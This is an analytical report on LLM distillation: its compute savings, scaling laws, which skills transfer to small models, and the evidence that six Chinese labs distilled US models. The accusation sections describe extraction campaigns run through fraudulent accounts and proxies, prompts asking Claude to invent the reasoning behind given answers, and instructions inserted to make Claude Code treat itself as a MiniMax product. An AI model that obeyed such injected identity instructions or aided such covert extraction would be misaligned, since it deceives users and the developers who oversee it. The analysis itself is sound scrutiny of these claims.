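Some published comparisons give very large savings. DeepSeek trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on the outputs of an updated R1, and the resulting model scored 86% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. Alibaba's far larger Qwen3-235B scored 85.7%, but Wani and colleagues at Lenovo write that it took nearly 60,000 times more training compute than the distilled model.

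Their figure for the distilled model, 8.5 × 10^20 FLOP, covers only the compute R1 used to write the examples and the compute the student used to learn from them. They left out the pretraining of Qwen3-8B, which they put at 1.73 × 10^24 elsewhere in the paper. They also left out the training of R1, which they put at 5.2 × 10^24. Their figure for Qwen3-235B is too high as well, because they counted all 235 billion of its parameters for every token, although only 22 billion are active at a time. Correcting these points one by one changes the ratio drastically:

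| What the comparison counts | Qwen3-235B (FLOP) | Distilled 8B model (FLOP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 5.1 × 10^25 | 8.5 × 10^20 | about 60,000 |
| Adding the 8B model's pretraining | 5.1 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 29 |
| Counting only active parameters | 4.8 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.7 |
| Adding the teacher's training | 4.8 × 10^24 | 6.9 × 10^24 | 0.7 |

DeepSeek used very little extra compute because it started from Qwen3-8B, whose parameters Alibaba had already released. Two doubtful assumptions in Wani and colleagues' estimate of that compute largely cancel out. They assumed 750 tokens per example rather than 5,000, and they counted all of R1's parameters rather than the 37 billion that are active. Changing both gives about 5 × 10^20 FLOP. But a lab that builds its own base model must also spend compute on pretraining, and for that lab the ratio is closer to three than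 to 60,000.

Even the threefold figure can't be credited to R1's outputs. Before DeepSeek trained it on them, Qwen3-8B already scored 76% on AIME and 62% on the science test GPQA Diamond. Afterwards it scored 86% and 61.1%, so R1 added ten points in mathematics and nothing in science, where Qwen3-235B scored 71.1%. Wani and colleagues call the original Qwen3-8B "vanilla", meaning not distilled, but according to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), Alibaba distils small Qwen3 models from a big one.

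Older models without reasoning training gained much more. DeepSeek trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on R1's outputs, raising its AIME score from 10% to 50.4% and its GPQA score from 30.4% to 49%. Llama 3.3 70B went from 22.5% to 70% on AIME and from 46.7% to 65.2% on GPQA. By Wani and colleagues' figures, Meta had used more compute on the 70B model, 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, than DeepSeek used on R1. The 70B model already had plenty of pretraining, and a small number of traces could supply the reasoning skills it lacked, which DeepSeek had developed through RL.

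### When distilling beats ordinary training

Whether distillation saves compute at all also depends on if the teacher's training is counted. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues at Apple and the University of Oxford studied this for pretraining in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025). They trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. They used distillation in the 2015 sense, with soft targets.

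They measured each model by its cross-entropy, which is the average loss per token on text it hasn't seen. Lower is better. Their formula predicts the student's cross-entropy, L_S:

$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{\tilde L_S\, d_1}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha'}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta'}}\right)^{\gamma'}$$

The formula has three main inputs: the student's number of parameters (N_S), the number of tokens the student trains on (D_S), and the teacher's cross-entropy (L_T). The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through L_T. L̃_S is the cross-entropy that the same student would reach with ordinary training on the same number of tokens, which an earlier formula predicts from N_S and D_S. The remaining letters are constants that the researchers fitted to their experiments.

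In the formula, the student's loss equals the teacher's loss plus a shortfall. The last bracket shrinks the shortfall when the student is bigger or trains on more text. The part before it increases the shortfall as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to imitate. Beyond some point, this increase outweighs the drop in the teacher's own loss, so a better teacher produces a worse student. Researchers call this the capacity gap. The formula matched the experiments to within about 1%.

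The researchers then asked how best to spend a fixed amount of compute. Simplified, the cost of distillation has three parts:

$$\text{FLOP} \approx 6N_S D_S + 2N_T D_S + 6N_T D_T$$

Distillation uses compute for the student's training, for the teacher's calculation of probabilities for the student's text, and for the teacher's own training. For a student with 10 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens, and a teacher with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens, the student's training takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP, the probabilities 2 × 10^23 and the teacher's training 6 × 10^24. The teacher's training makes up 96% of the total.

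Busbridge and colleagues found that a developer who must supply the compute for all three parts and wants only one student should skip the teacher and use all the compute for ordinary training. If the teacher already exists, or the developer can use it many times, distillation gives a better student up to a threshold of student compute that rises with the student's size. Beyond that threshold, ordinary training catches up because the teacher's errors limit the distilled student. A teacher therefore helps most when the student has little compute.

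*Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern in electricity use. For a single student, the energy needed to run the teacher made distillation less efficient than ordinary supervised fine-tuning, especially when the student was small. Distillation became competitive when the teacher's energy use was spread over several students or experiments.

A lab that trains on a rival's outputs doesn't have to train the teacher model, which takes the largest share of the compute, because the rival has already trained it. Distillation can therefore save compute for one lab without saving any for the industry as a whole.

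The teacher also doesn't need to be the best available. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) describes pretraining experiments with 24 teachers, from 0.7 to 8 billion parameters, each trained on 10 to 300 billion tokens. Larger and longer-trained teachers generally helped more, but even teachers weaker than the student helped if the researchers chose the right balance between learning from the teacher and from the text.

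These results cover small models, measured by how well they predict ordinary web text, so they don't show how much compute a frontier lab would save. The method also needs the teacher's probabilities for the entire pretraining text, which an API customer can't get. Running an open-weight teacher as large as the student over that text would add a third to the student's training compute. Most labs instead use text-based distillation, which needs far fewer tokens, and they judge the results on tests of mathematics, programming and science.

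### Which abilities survive in a smaller student

Epoch AI's scores for the Qwen2.5 models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 show that how much performance a small student loses depends heavily on the test. MATH is a set of competition-style mathematics problems, easier than AIME.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
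| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student has about 4% of R1's active parameters. It kept 86% of R1's score on MATH, 47% on GPQA and 36% on AIME. The GPQA result is worse than it looks, because random guessing on its four-option questions would score 25%. Distillation from text didn't transfer all of R1's ability even to the 32B student, which has nearly as many active parameters as R1 but scored seven points lower on AIME and nine points lower on GPQA.

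An early study of imitation had found much less transfer. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. People who compared the answers rated these models as competitive with ChatGPT, but on more targeted tests the models closed little or none of the gap in tasks that their training data didn't cover heavily. They had picked up ChatGPT's style but not its accuracy. Wani and colleagues still cite the study as evidence that fine-tuning changes a model's style without giving it new knowledge.

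Reasoning traces are part of why this result changed. The 2023 models were trained mostly on finished answers, while the models distilled from R1 were also trained on the intermediate steps, with about 27 times as many tokens as the largest dataset in the earlier study contained. The base models had also improved. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers, so a model can't gain points through style, and the rise in Llama 3.1 8B's score from 10% to 50.4% must reflect better mathematics.

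The finding about coverage still holds. In *Scale or Reason?* (2025), Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues had Qwen3-235B answer the same prompts twice, once with reasoning mode on and once with it off. They trained Qwen2.5 students of five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on one set of answers or the other, and tested them on 18 benchmarks.

They repeated the experiment using only mathematics training data. On general questions that require a written answer, the smallest student averaged 31.8 when it learned from plain answers and 8.2 when it learned from reasoning traces. The 14B student lost only 1.6 points. Plain answers to the same mathematics problems didn't cause this drop, so the researchers blame the long reasoning format rather than the subject.

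Narrow benchmarks make distilled models look more capable than they are. Labs collect many of their traces in mathematics and programming, and popular benchmarks cover the same subjects, because a program can check the answers. A mathematics benchmark therefore tests the student on what its training covered most heavily.

These subjects also suit small models, since competition mathematics relies more on methods than on knowing many facts. The students lost more on GPQA, which needs both. Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's essay, notes that the "mini" models OpenAI distilled from larger ones often do worse on tasks that require a lot of recall. The experiments with on-policy distillation also suggested that skills are easier to transfer than facts.

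Easy tests also understate differences in ability, because when models score near the maximum, even a large difference changes the score by only a few points. On MATH, the 7B student scored less than five points below R1 but made more than twice as many errors, getting 7.2% of the problems wrong compared with 2.7% for R1.

Developers can also choose training examples that resemble a particular test. Ho calls such models "benchmaxxed", meaning they are optimised for specific benchmarks and do less well in general. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* gives the example of a small DeepSeek model whose score on one mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after distillation on 800,000 examples. That is a real improvement, but it gives little indication of how the model would do at law, translation or customer service. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese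 documents, published as The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, found that distillation helps developers preserve selected skills in smaller systems but can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities.

### Estimates of the overall gain

In April 2026, Ho tried to estimate the gain from distillation across a broad range of skills. He first compared the pretraining compute of R1's Qwen students with what an undistilled model would need to match them. The students needed several times less on GPQA and several orders of magnitude less on MATH. He distrusted the result because the two figures were so far apart, and looked for cases where a model kept about 95% of its teacher's performance in many subjects.

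One case was Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so Olmo 3 used about a sixth of the compute. But its developers used many other methods besides distillation, so Ho treats a sixfold saving as the upper limit for distillation alone. The other case was OpenAI's mini models. Judging by their speed, they may have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Ho admits that the mini models are quite a bit worse on some benchmarks.

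Epoch AI guesses from these cases that distillation cuts the training compute needed for broad skills several-fold, but less than tenfold. Ho thinks the saving on narrow skills can be much larger. He would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher had the same broad abilities. He calls the evidence patchy. The mini models are also weak support for his conclusion about poorer labs, because OpenAI had full access to its own teacher models.

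The very large saving on MATH also depends on how a lab without distillation would use its compute. Ho compared the students with models that had improved through more pretraining, an inefficient way to get better at mathematics. RL improves mathematical performance much more with less compute, as OpenAI's step from GPT-4o to o1 showed. A lab that can run its own RL would need far less extra compute to match a distilled student on MATH than the pretraining comparison suggests.

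Boizard and colleagues' experiment offers another way to estimate the gain, although it compared two kinds of distillation, from plain answers and from traces, rather than distillation with none. Traces were 5 to 20 times longer than plain answers, so training on them took correspondingly more compute. For the same training compute, a larger student trained on plain answers usually did at least as well as a smaller one trained on traces. On general multiple-choice questions, for example, a 7B student trained on plain answers matched a 3B student trained on traces while using a fifth of the compute. Traces were worth the extra compute only on questions with open-ended answers, and mainly for students of 7 billion parameters or more. Students that trained on plain answers first and on traces for only the last quarter of their data got most of the benefit of traces.

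But the researchers counted only the compute for this last stage of training. A lab that makes its own models must also pretrain the larger student, which takes far more compute than either kind of distillation. If Alibaba pretrained every size of Qwen2.5 on the same amount of text, the 14B model took almost five times as much compute to pretrain as the 3B model. On open-ended mathematics questions, the 3B student with traces scored 55.4 and the 14B student with plain answers scored 53.6, so traces were worth nearly five times the pretraining compute. On general multiple-choice questions, the 3B student with traces scored 75.6, between the 3B and 7B students with plain answers (72.0 and 79.1), so traces were worth at most a little over twice the compute. These results fit Ho's estimate of a several-fold gain, with the largest savings in mathematics.

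In the future, more of the saving could come from replacing RL. Hugging Face cites Alibaba's report that, for small Qwen3 models, on-policy distillation gave better results than RL with about a tenth of the GPU-hours. According to Hindustan Times, American firms now use more than half of their computing resources for RL-related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. If RL takes half of a model's training compute and distillation removes nine-tenths of that, the total falls from 100 units to 55, a 1.8-fold saving. If RL takes only a twentieth, the saving is 4.5%.

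This calculation is optimistic for a lab that distils from a rival. Alibaba had its own teacher's probabilities, but a lab distilling from a rival may have only the rival's text, and researchers dispute how much RL that text can replace near the frontier. The benefit also varies between small models. In figures that Boizard and colleagues collected, a DeepSeek model averaged 71.6 across benchmarks after distillation from R1 and 58.5 after RL alone. For a 24-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral, the corresponding averages were 60.7 and 58.9.

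A teacher might also reduce the compute a lab uses for experiments, if the lab learns from the teacher's outputs which skills are worth training. The evidence for this is thin. A lab that follows others should need fewer experiments and so devote a larger share of its research compute to final training runs. Epoch AI found that MiniMax's spending fits this pattern but Zhipu AI's does not.

Some analysts estimate the gain in months instead. Hindustan Times reports that Chinese AI is about three to six months behind the best American models, and that Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington estimates the gap could almost double without distillation. Distillation would then be worth up to three to six months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the gap at six to seven months, and at 13 to 14 if Chinese labs couldn't follow closely behind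 American ones. The longer estimate also reflects the loss of other ways of following, such as copying efficient methods, training on the same RL environments and stealing secrets.

Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year, which gives a way to convert months saved into compute. A lab that reaches a capability three months sooner does so without the improvement in algorithms that those months would have brought. On this estimate, saving three months is equivalent to having about 1.6 times the compute, and saving six months to about 2.4 times. ChinaTalk's seven months, which cover all the ways of following combined, would be equivalent to 2.8 times. The true figures would be higher if the lab's supply of chips also grew during the delay. They are also very uncertain, since across the range that Ho and colleagues give, six months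 could be equivalent to anything from no extra compute to seven times as much.

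## Which Chinese labs are accused of distilling US models, and on what evidence?

American AI companies and government agencies have accused six Chinese firms of training models on the outputs of US models without permission: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also called Zhipu AI). Some researchers in China describe distilling US models in published papers, so the practice certainly happens there. It is harder to tell how much the best-known Chinese models depend on it, because the accusers have published totals and descriptions but not the records behind them.

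Most of the public detail comes from two documents. Anthropic's blog post *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) covers three of the firms. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), covers all six. In the table, an exchange is one request to a model and its reply.

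| Date | Accuser | Accused | Amount alleged | What the accuser made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | OpenAI | DeepSeek | None reported | Statements to the press |
| 12 February 2026 | OpenAI | DeepSeek | None reported | Memo to a House committee on methods of access |
| 23 February 2026 | Anthropic | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges | Blog post on targets and signs of coordination |
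| 23 February 2026 | Anthropic | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million exchanges | Same post |
| 23 February 2026 | Anthropic | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges | Same post |
| 10 June 2026 | Anthropic | Alibaba | Over 28.8 million exchanges | Letter to two senators |
| September 2026 | NSA, CISA and FBI | All six firms | "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" | Lists of US models and the skills the firms wanted |

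*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Washington think tank SCSP, adds up Anthropic's figures to at least 44.8 million exchanges. Anthropic's four separate counts come to 45.35 million, and SCSP's total is probably lower because it uses Anthropic's rounded February total of 16 million. SCSP warns that these are Anthropic's allegations and that nobody has independently verified them.

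### OpenAI's accusations against DeepSeek

Soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI and its partner Microsoft began investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained data without authorisation, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times. OpenAI said the two companies had been banning accounts they suspected of distillation, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

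A House committee that investigates China concluded in 2025 that it was "highly likely" DeepSeek had created R1 by unlawfully distilling OpenAI's models. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, quoted this finding in testimony to the committee in April 2026 and said independent reporting supported it.

OpenAI gave the committee more detail in its February 2026 memo. It said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers, which pass requests on and hide where they came from, and that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically. OpenAI also said that Chinese developers were no longer only extracting reasoning traces but also generating synthetic data, cleaning it on a large scale and training models on preferences between answers, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers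 accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*.

The use of routers is weak evidence of distillation. OpenAI doesn't offer its services in China, so a DeepSeek engineer who wanted help with a spreadsheet would also have to hide their location. Automated collection is stronger evidence, but labs also send rivals' models thousands of automated requests to compare benchmark scores. Without the number of requests or examples of the prompts, outsiders can't tell distillation from benchmarking.

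On the same day as OpenAI's memo, Google published a complaint about a campaign of over 100,000 prompts that aimed to reproduce the reasoning of its Gemini models in languages other than English. Computer Weekly doesn't connect this campaign to a particular lab.

### DeepSeek's account of how it built R1

During peer review of the R1 paper at *Nature*, DeepSeek's researchers denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025). They also acknowledged that the model's pretraining data included AI-generated web text.

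According to DeepSeek's supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the few thousand readable examples for R1's first SFT stage began as R1-Zero's own correct attempts. Human annotators rewrote some in a more conversational style, a language model rewrote others to match, and people checked the results.

After a first round of RL on this data, the resulting model wrote about 600,000 more reasoning examples. For programming problems, DeepSeek collected 7,655 tasks from two competition websites and used its own V2.5 model to write programs that generate the tests. In this account, DeepSeek names only its own models as reasoning teachers.

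R1-Zero makes the account plausible, because it did almost as well as R1 on the AIME mathematics competition and so could supply good traces.

But the denial covers only reasoning examples from OpenAI. About 200,000 of R1's roughly 800,000 SFT examples were on other subjects, such as writing and translation, and DeepSeek took some of these from V3's SFT data. The denial doesn't settle where that earlier data came from.

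DeepSeek hasn't published its training data, so outsiders can't check it for output from US models. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes the company as saying it uses public information from the internet and proprietary data from third parties under signed agreements. A supplier could have used a US model to write some of that data, and its agreement with DeepSeek wouldn't necessarily reveal this.

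### Anthropic's counts

In a February post about more recent activity, Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to reach Claude, which it doesn't sell in China. The labs went through commercial proxy services, which resell access through large networks of accounts and replace any account Anthropic bans. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

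Because of this mixing, the accuracy of the counts depends on how well Anthropic identified which requests came from which lab. Anthropic says it linked each campaign to a lab "with high confidence", using internet addresses, signs of shared infrastructure and request metadata (information that accompanies a request, such as the account and software that sent it). In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

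MiniMax made almost 80% of the exchanges. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before the company released the model it was training, and found that the campaign's timing matched the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Ordinary customers also switch quickly to better models, and many use Claude for coding, as MiniMax did. Anthropic's case therefore depends heavily on the repetitive structure of the prompts.

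Anthropic published one approximate example of such a prompt, which isn't specific to any of the three labs. The user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give insights backed by "complete and transparent reasoning". One such request looks harmless on its own, but Anthropic says variations on it arrived tens of thousands of times through hundreds of coordinated accounts.

Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of several types to collect material on coding, data analysis, image understanding and agents that operate a computer. Anthropic identified the lab by matching request metadata to the public profiles of its senior staff. Later in the campaign, Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.

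DeepSeek, the firm Americans most often associate with distillation, made less than 1% of the exchanges. Its accounts sent requests at coordinated times and shared payment methods, and Anthropic traced them to specific researchers. In one technique, the accounts gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to imagine and write out the reasoning behind that answer. A student model can learn from this reasoning even though it may not match the steps Claude originally took.

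DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers and write acceptable replies to politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents or party leaders. Anthropic thinks the replies were probably for training DeepSeek's models to steer conversations away from censored subjects. Such training would add little capability, so even an accurate count of exchanges overstates how much capability was transferred. But a small number of good examples can be very valuable, as R1's first supervised fine-tuning stage showed.

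The accusation against Alibaba involves much larger numbers. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic made the accusation in a letter to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the two senior members of the Senate Banking Committee. Anthropic said that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen lab had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's capabilities between 22 April and 5 June 2026. Alibaba didn't immediately respond to a request for comment.

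Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* (2026) quotes the letter, which calls this "the largest known distillation attack on Anthropic to date". The alleged attack targeted software engineering, agentic reasoning and multi-step tasks. Anthropic's spokesperson declined to give CNBC further details.

The Alibaba figures work out to about 640,000 exchanges a day, or 26 per account. A busy programmer could easily send that many, so the accounts would look suspicious only as a group. If each exchange was 10,000 to 25,000 tokens long, as Lambert assumed for the earlier campaigns, the total was 290 to 720 billion tokens, or 14 to 36 times the size of Olmo 3's SFT dataset. The length is a guess, and a lab would discard many of the replies.

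Anthropic's counts are probably the best available measure of how much material Chinese labs collected from Claude. They could be too low, because Anthropic counts only the activity it detects, or too high, if they include ordinary use by engineers. Anthropic can't tell from its own records what the labs did with the replies.

Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion. It sells a competing product, and it argues in the February post that distillation strengthens the case for the chip export controls it has long supported. In the June letter, it asked Congress to penalise Chinese labs responsible for distillation. These interests are a reason to want independent checks, but Anthropic would take a considerable risk if it invented a campaign and linked it to staff at named companies.

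### The September 2026 advisory

The White House made similar accusations in an April 2026 memo, described in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, also argued that the abilities of distilled models might not hold up as methods of detecting distillation improved. The three agencies' advisory followed in September and made separate claims about each firm. The last row of the table includes details from Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

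| Firm | Period | US models on the agencies' list | Claimed purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | 12, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 | Training V3 and R1, in areas such as legal work, writing and agentic tasks |
| Moonshot | Since at least mid-2025 | 18 entries, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5 | Software engineering, mathematics, SFT and RL for Kimi models |
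| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude 4, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet, GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer service and image creation |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus and three Gemini models | Reasoning traces and software engineering for M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Nine Claude and GPT models | Coding and agentic tasks for Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Reasoning traces, from billions of tokens |

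The agencies link GPT-4o to Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Claude Fable 5 to Kimi K3, though others dispute how much K3 owes to Fable. They also say that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to develop its own software. MiniMax inserted instructions meant to make Claude Code treat itself as a MiniMax product. Using a tool to write software is different from training a model on its outputs, but a count of exchanges could include both.

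An intelligence agency may know things that a model provider can't, such as what a lab did with the text after collecting it. But the advisory includes no logs, documents or account of how the agencies obtained their findings. The agencies may also have relied partly on the records behind the companies' claims, since Anthropic said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with the authorities.

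The agencies' list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that anyone can download, so using it doesn't require fraudulent accounts. The list also has separate entries for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana, which are two names for the same Google model. These entries suggest that the agencies copied names from their records without much editing.

The advisory's boldest claim is that distillation is the core of these firms' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". The agencies base this on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which indicate how hard a lab tried to collect outputs but not how much its models improved. The stated scale of billions of tokens isn't decisive either, since Olmo 3's SFT dataset alone had 20 billion. The agencies also judge that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, which is a much weaker claim than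 that it ordered them.

### Teachers newer than their students

The dates in the agencies' claim about DeepSeek are inconsistent. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled the 12 listed models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of those models came out.

| Listed US model | Release | Before the first R1? | Before the second half of 2025? |
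|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No | Yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No | No |

The remaining two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", aren't official names. OpenAI released GPT-4o mini in July 2024 and GPT-4.1 mini and nano in April 2025, so the agencies may mean any of these.

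One possible explanation is that the agencies use "V3" and "R1" for whole families of models. DeepSeek released an updated V3 in March 2025 and an updated R1 about two months later, followed by V3.1 and V3.2 later in the year. Some developers claimed that the updated R1 had learned from Gemini, according to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), and the Gemini 2.5 models on the list came out early enough for that. The agencies seem to use MiniMax's model names loosely too. MiniMax released its first M2 model in October 2025, a few weeks before Google released Gemini 3 Pro, one of M2's supposed teachers. MiniMax could have used Gemini 3 Pro for the M2.1 update that December.

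Loose names don't explain everything, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out about three months after the middle of 2025. Either the end of the stated period is also wrong, or DeepSeek's use of the later models belongs to a different campaign. A provider's logs can show precisely which US models DeepSeek's accounts queried, but they can't establish which DeepSeek models benefited. The agencies may have combined such records with a separate judgement about which models benefited. Logs that ran into late 2025 would include GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5, and someone summarising them might have attached the whole list to DeepSeek's two most famous models. A simple drafting error is also possible.

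Whichever of these explanations is right, the list is weak evidence that the original R1 copied its reasoning from an American model. It leaves out OpenAI's o1, the obvious candidate. Of the models it includes, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps GPT-4o mini were available in time, and none of them is a reasoning model.

The agencies' claims and DeepSeek's denial could both be partly true. DeepSeek could have used GPT-4o's answers on law or writing in V3's general SFT data without copying any of OpenAI's reasoning examples for R1. The public evidence of distillation from US models is weaker for R1 than for later Chinese models.

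### What the $5.6 million covered

The agencies also call the $5.6 million training cost that made DeepSeek famous misleading, because it leaves out "the true cost of the data acquired through extensive malicious distillation".

The figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3. DeepSeek multiplied the 2.788 million hours of chip time it used by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour, which gives $5.576 million. This covers V3's final training, mostly pretraining, on Nvidia's H800 chips. DeepSeek stated in the report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. It also excludes staff costs and the later RL that produced R1. News reports still compared it with the more than $100 million that OpenAI spent on GPT-4.

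The agencies' criticism is correct if DeepSeek used distilled data, but how much it matters depends on what they mean by "true cost". If they mean what DeepSeek paid for the data, the omission is probably small. At $25 per million tokens, DeepSeek would have had to buy 224 billion tokens to double the $5.6 million. At the same price, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic counted would have cost less than $100,000, using Lambert's upper estimate of their length.

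The missing experiments probably matter far more. If V3's final training took about 12% of research compute, as MiniMax's did in 2025, the total research compute would have cost about $47 million.

The agencies may instead mean what American companies spent creating the teacher models. Anthropic made this argument in its June letter, which called distillation "a massive subsidy for our geopolitical competitors". That cost could be enormous, but DeepSeek didn't pay it, so it wouldn't belong in DeepSeek's accounts. It does matter when someone uses the $5.6 million to estimate how cheaply a lab without access to a stronger model could do the same.

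### Chinese papers that describe it openly

The strongest evidence comes from Chinese researchers. The Reuters review, which The Straits Times published in November 2026, covers academic papers, patents, company disclosures and job advertisements. Some of the papers name the US model, the number of training examples and the Chinese model trained on them.

In November 2024, two months before R1 came out, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from o1, translating them with GPT-4o mini to make 10,750 examples in two languages, and using these to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In April 2025, Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the answers, then trained smaller Qwen models on them. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and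 the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems, and used the plans to help train a smaller model to organise such work.

These papers show that distillation from US models happened, and their evidence doesn't rely on American companies' claims. But the experiments are small, and none shows that a flagship Chinese model learned this way. They may not break any rules either, because OpenAI's ban on using its outputs to build competing models has some exceptions. The Reuters review also found that distillation has spread into industry, where software automates the collection of answers and specialists prepare them for training.

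The Alibaba paper strengthens the claims against the company because it shows that Alibaba's researchers trained Qwen models on OpenAI's outputs a year before the campaign that Anthropic reported. The combined public evidence is therefore strongest against Alibaba. The cases against Moonshot and MiniMax depend mainly on Anthropic's unpublished records, and those against StepFun and Z.AI mainly on the agencies' assertions.

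Chinese officials have defended distillation in general, but their defence doesn't address whether the six firms did what their accusers claim. At meetings in Chengdu in July 2026, US Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators that collecting model outputs could in some cases amount to intellectual-property theft. The Chinese side replied that distillation is a standard technique and that it was open to acting against theft, but it made no concrete commitments. This account comes from a US official.

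Chinese government documents encourage distillation but don't tell companies to distil American models. In January 2026, for example, eight agencies published a plan for AI in manufacturing that includes support for distilling models for industrial use. Chinese developers have asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection for training begins, according to one person familiar with the discussions. That suggests some of them already use foreign models in ways that come close to organised collection.

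A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor among several, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

### American labs learn from other companies' models too

According to Sequoia Capital's *To Distill, or Not to Distill?*, Thinking Machines could legally use Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as a teacher for Inkling because K2.5 is an open-weight model. Thinking Machines pretrained Inkling independently and used K2.5's outputs to start its supervised fine-tuning. Sequoia, a venture capital firm, argues that US companies can lawfully learn from Chinese models, while OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit the same kind of use of GPT and Claude. It wants American labs to sell other Western companies the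 right to train on their models.

Western developers also build on Chinese models. Sequoia cites a report that Qwen's share of new adaptations of open models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. A company that adapts Qwen benefits from the compute Alibaba used for pretraining and from any capabilities Alibaba gained by distilling US models.

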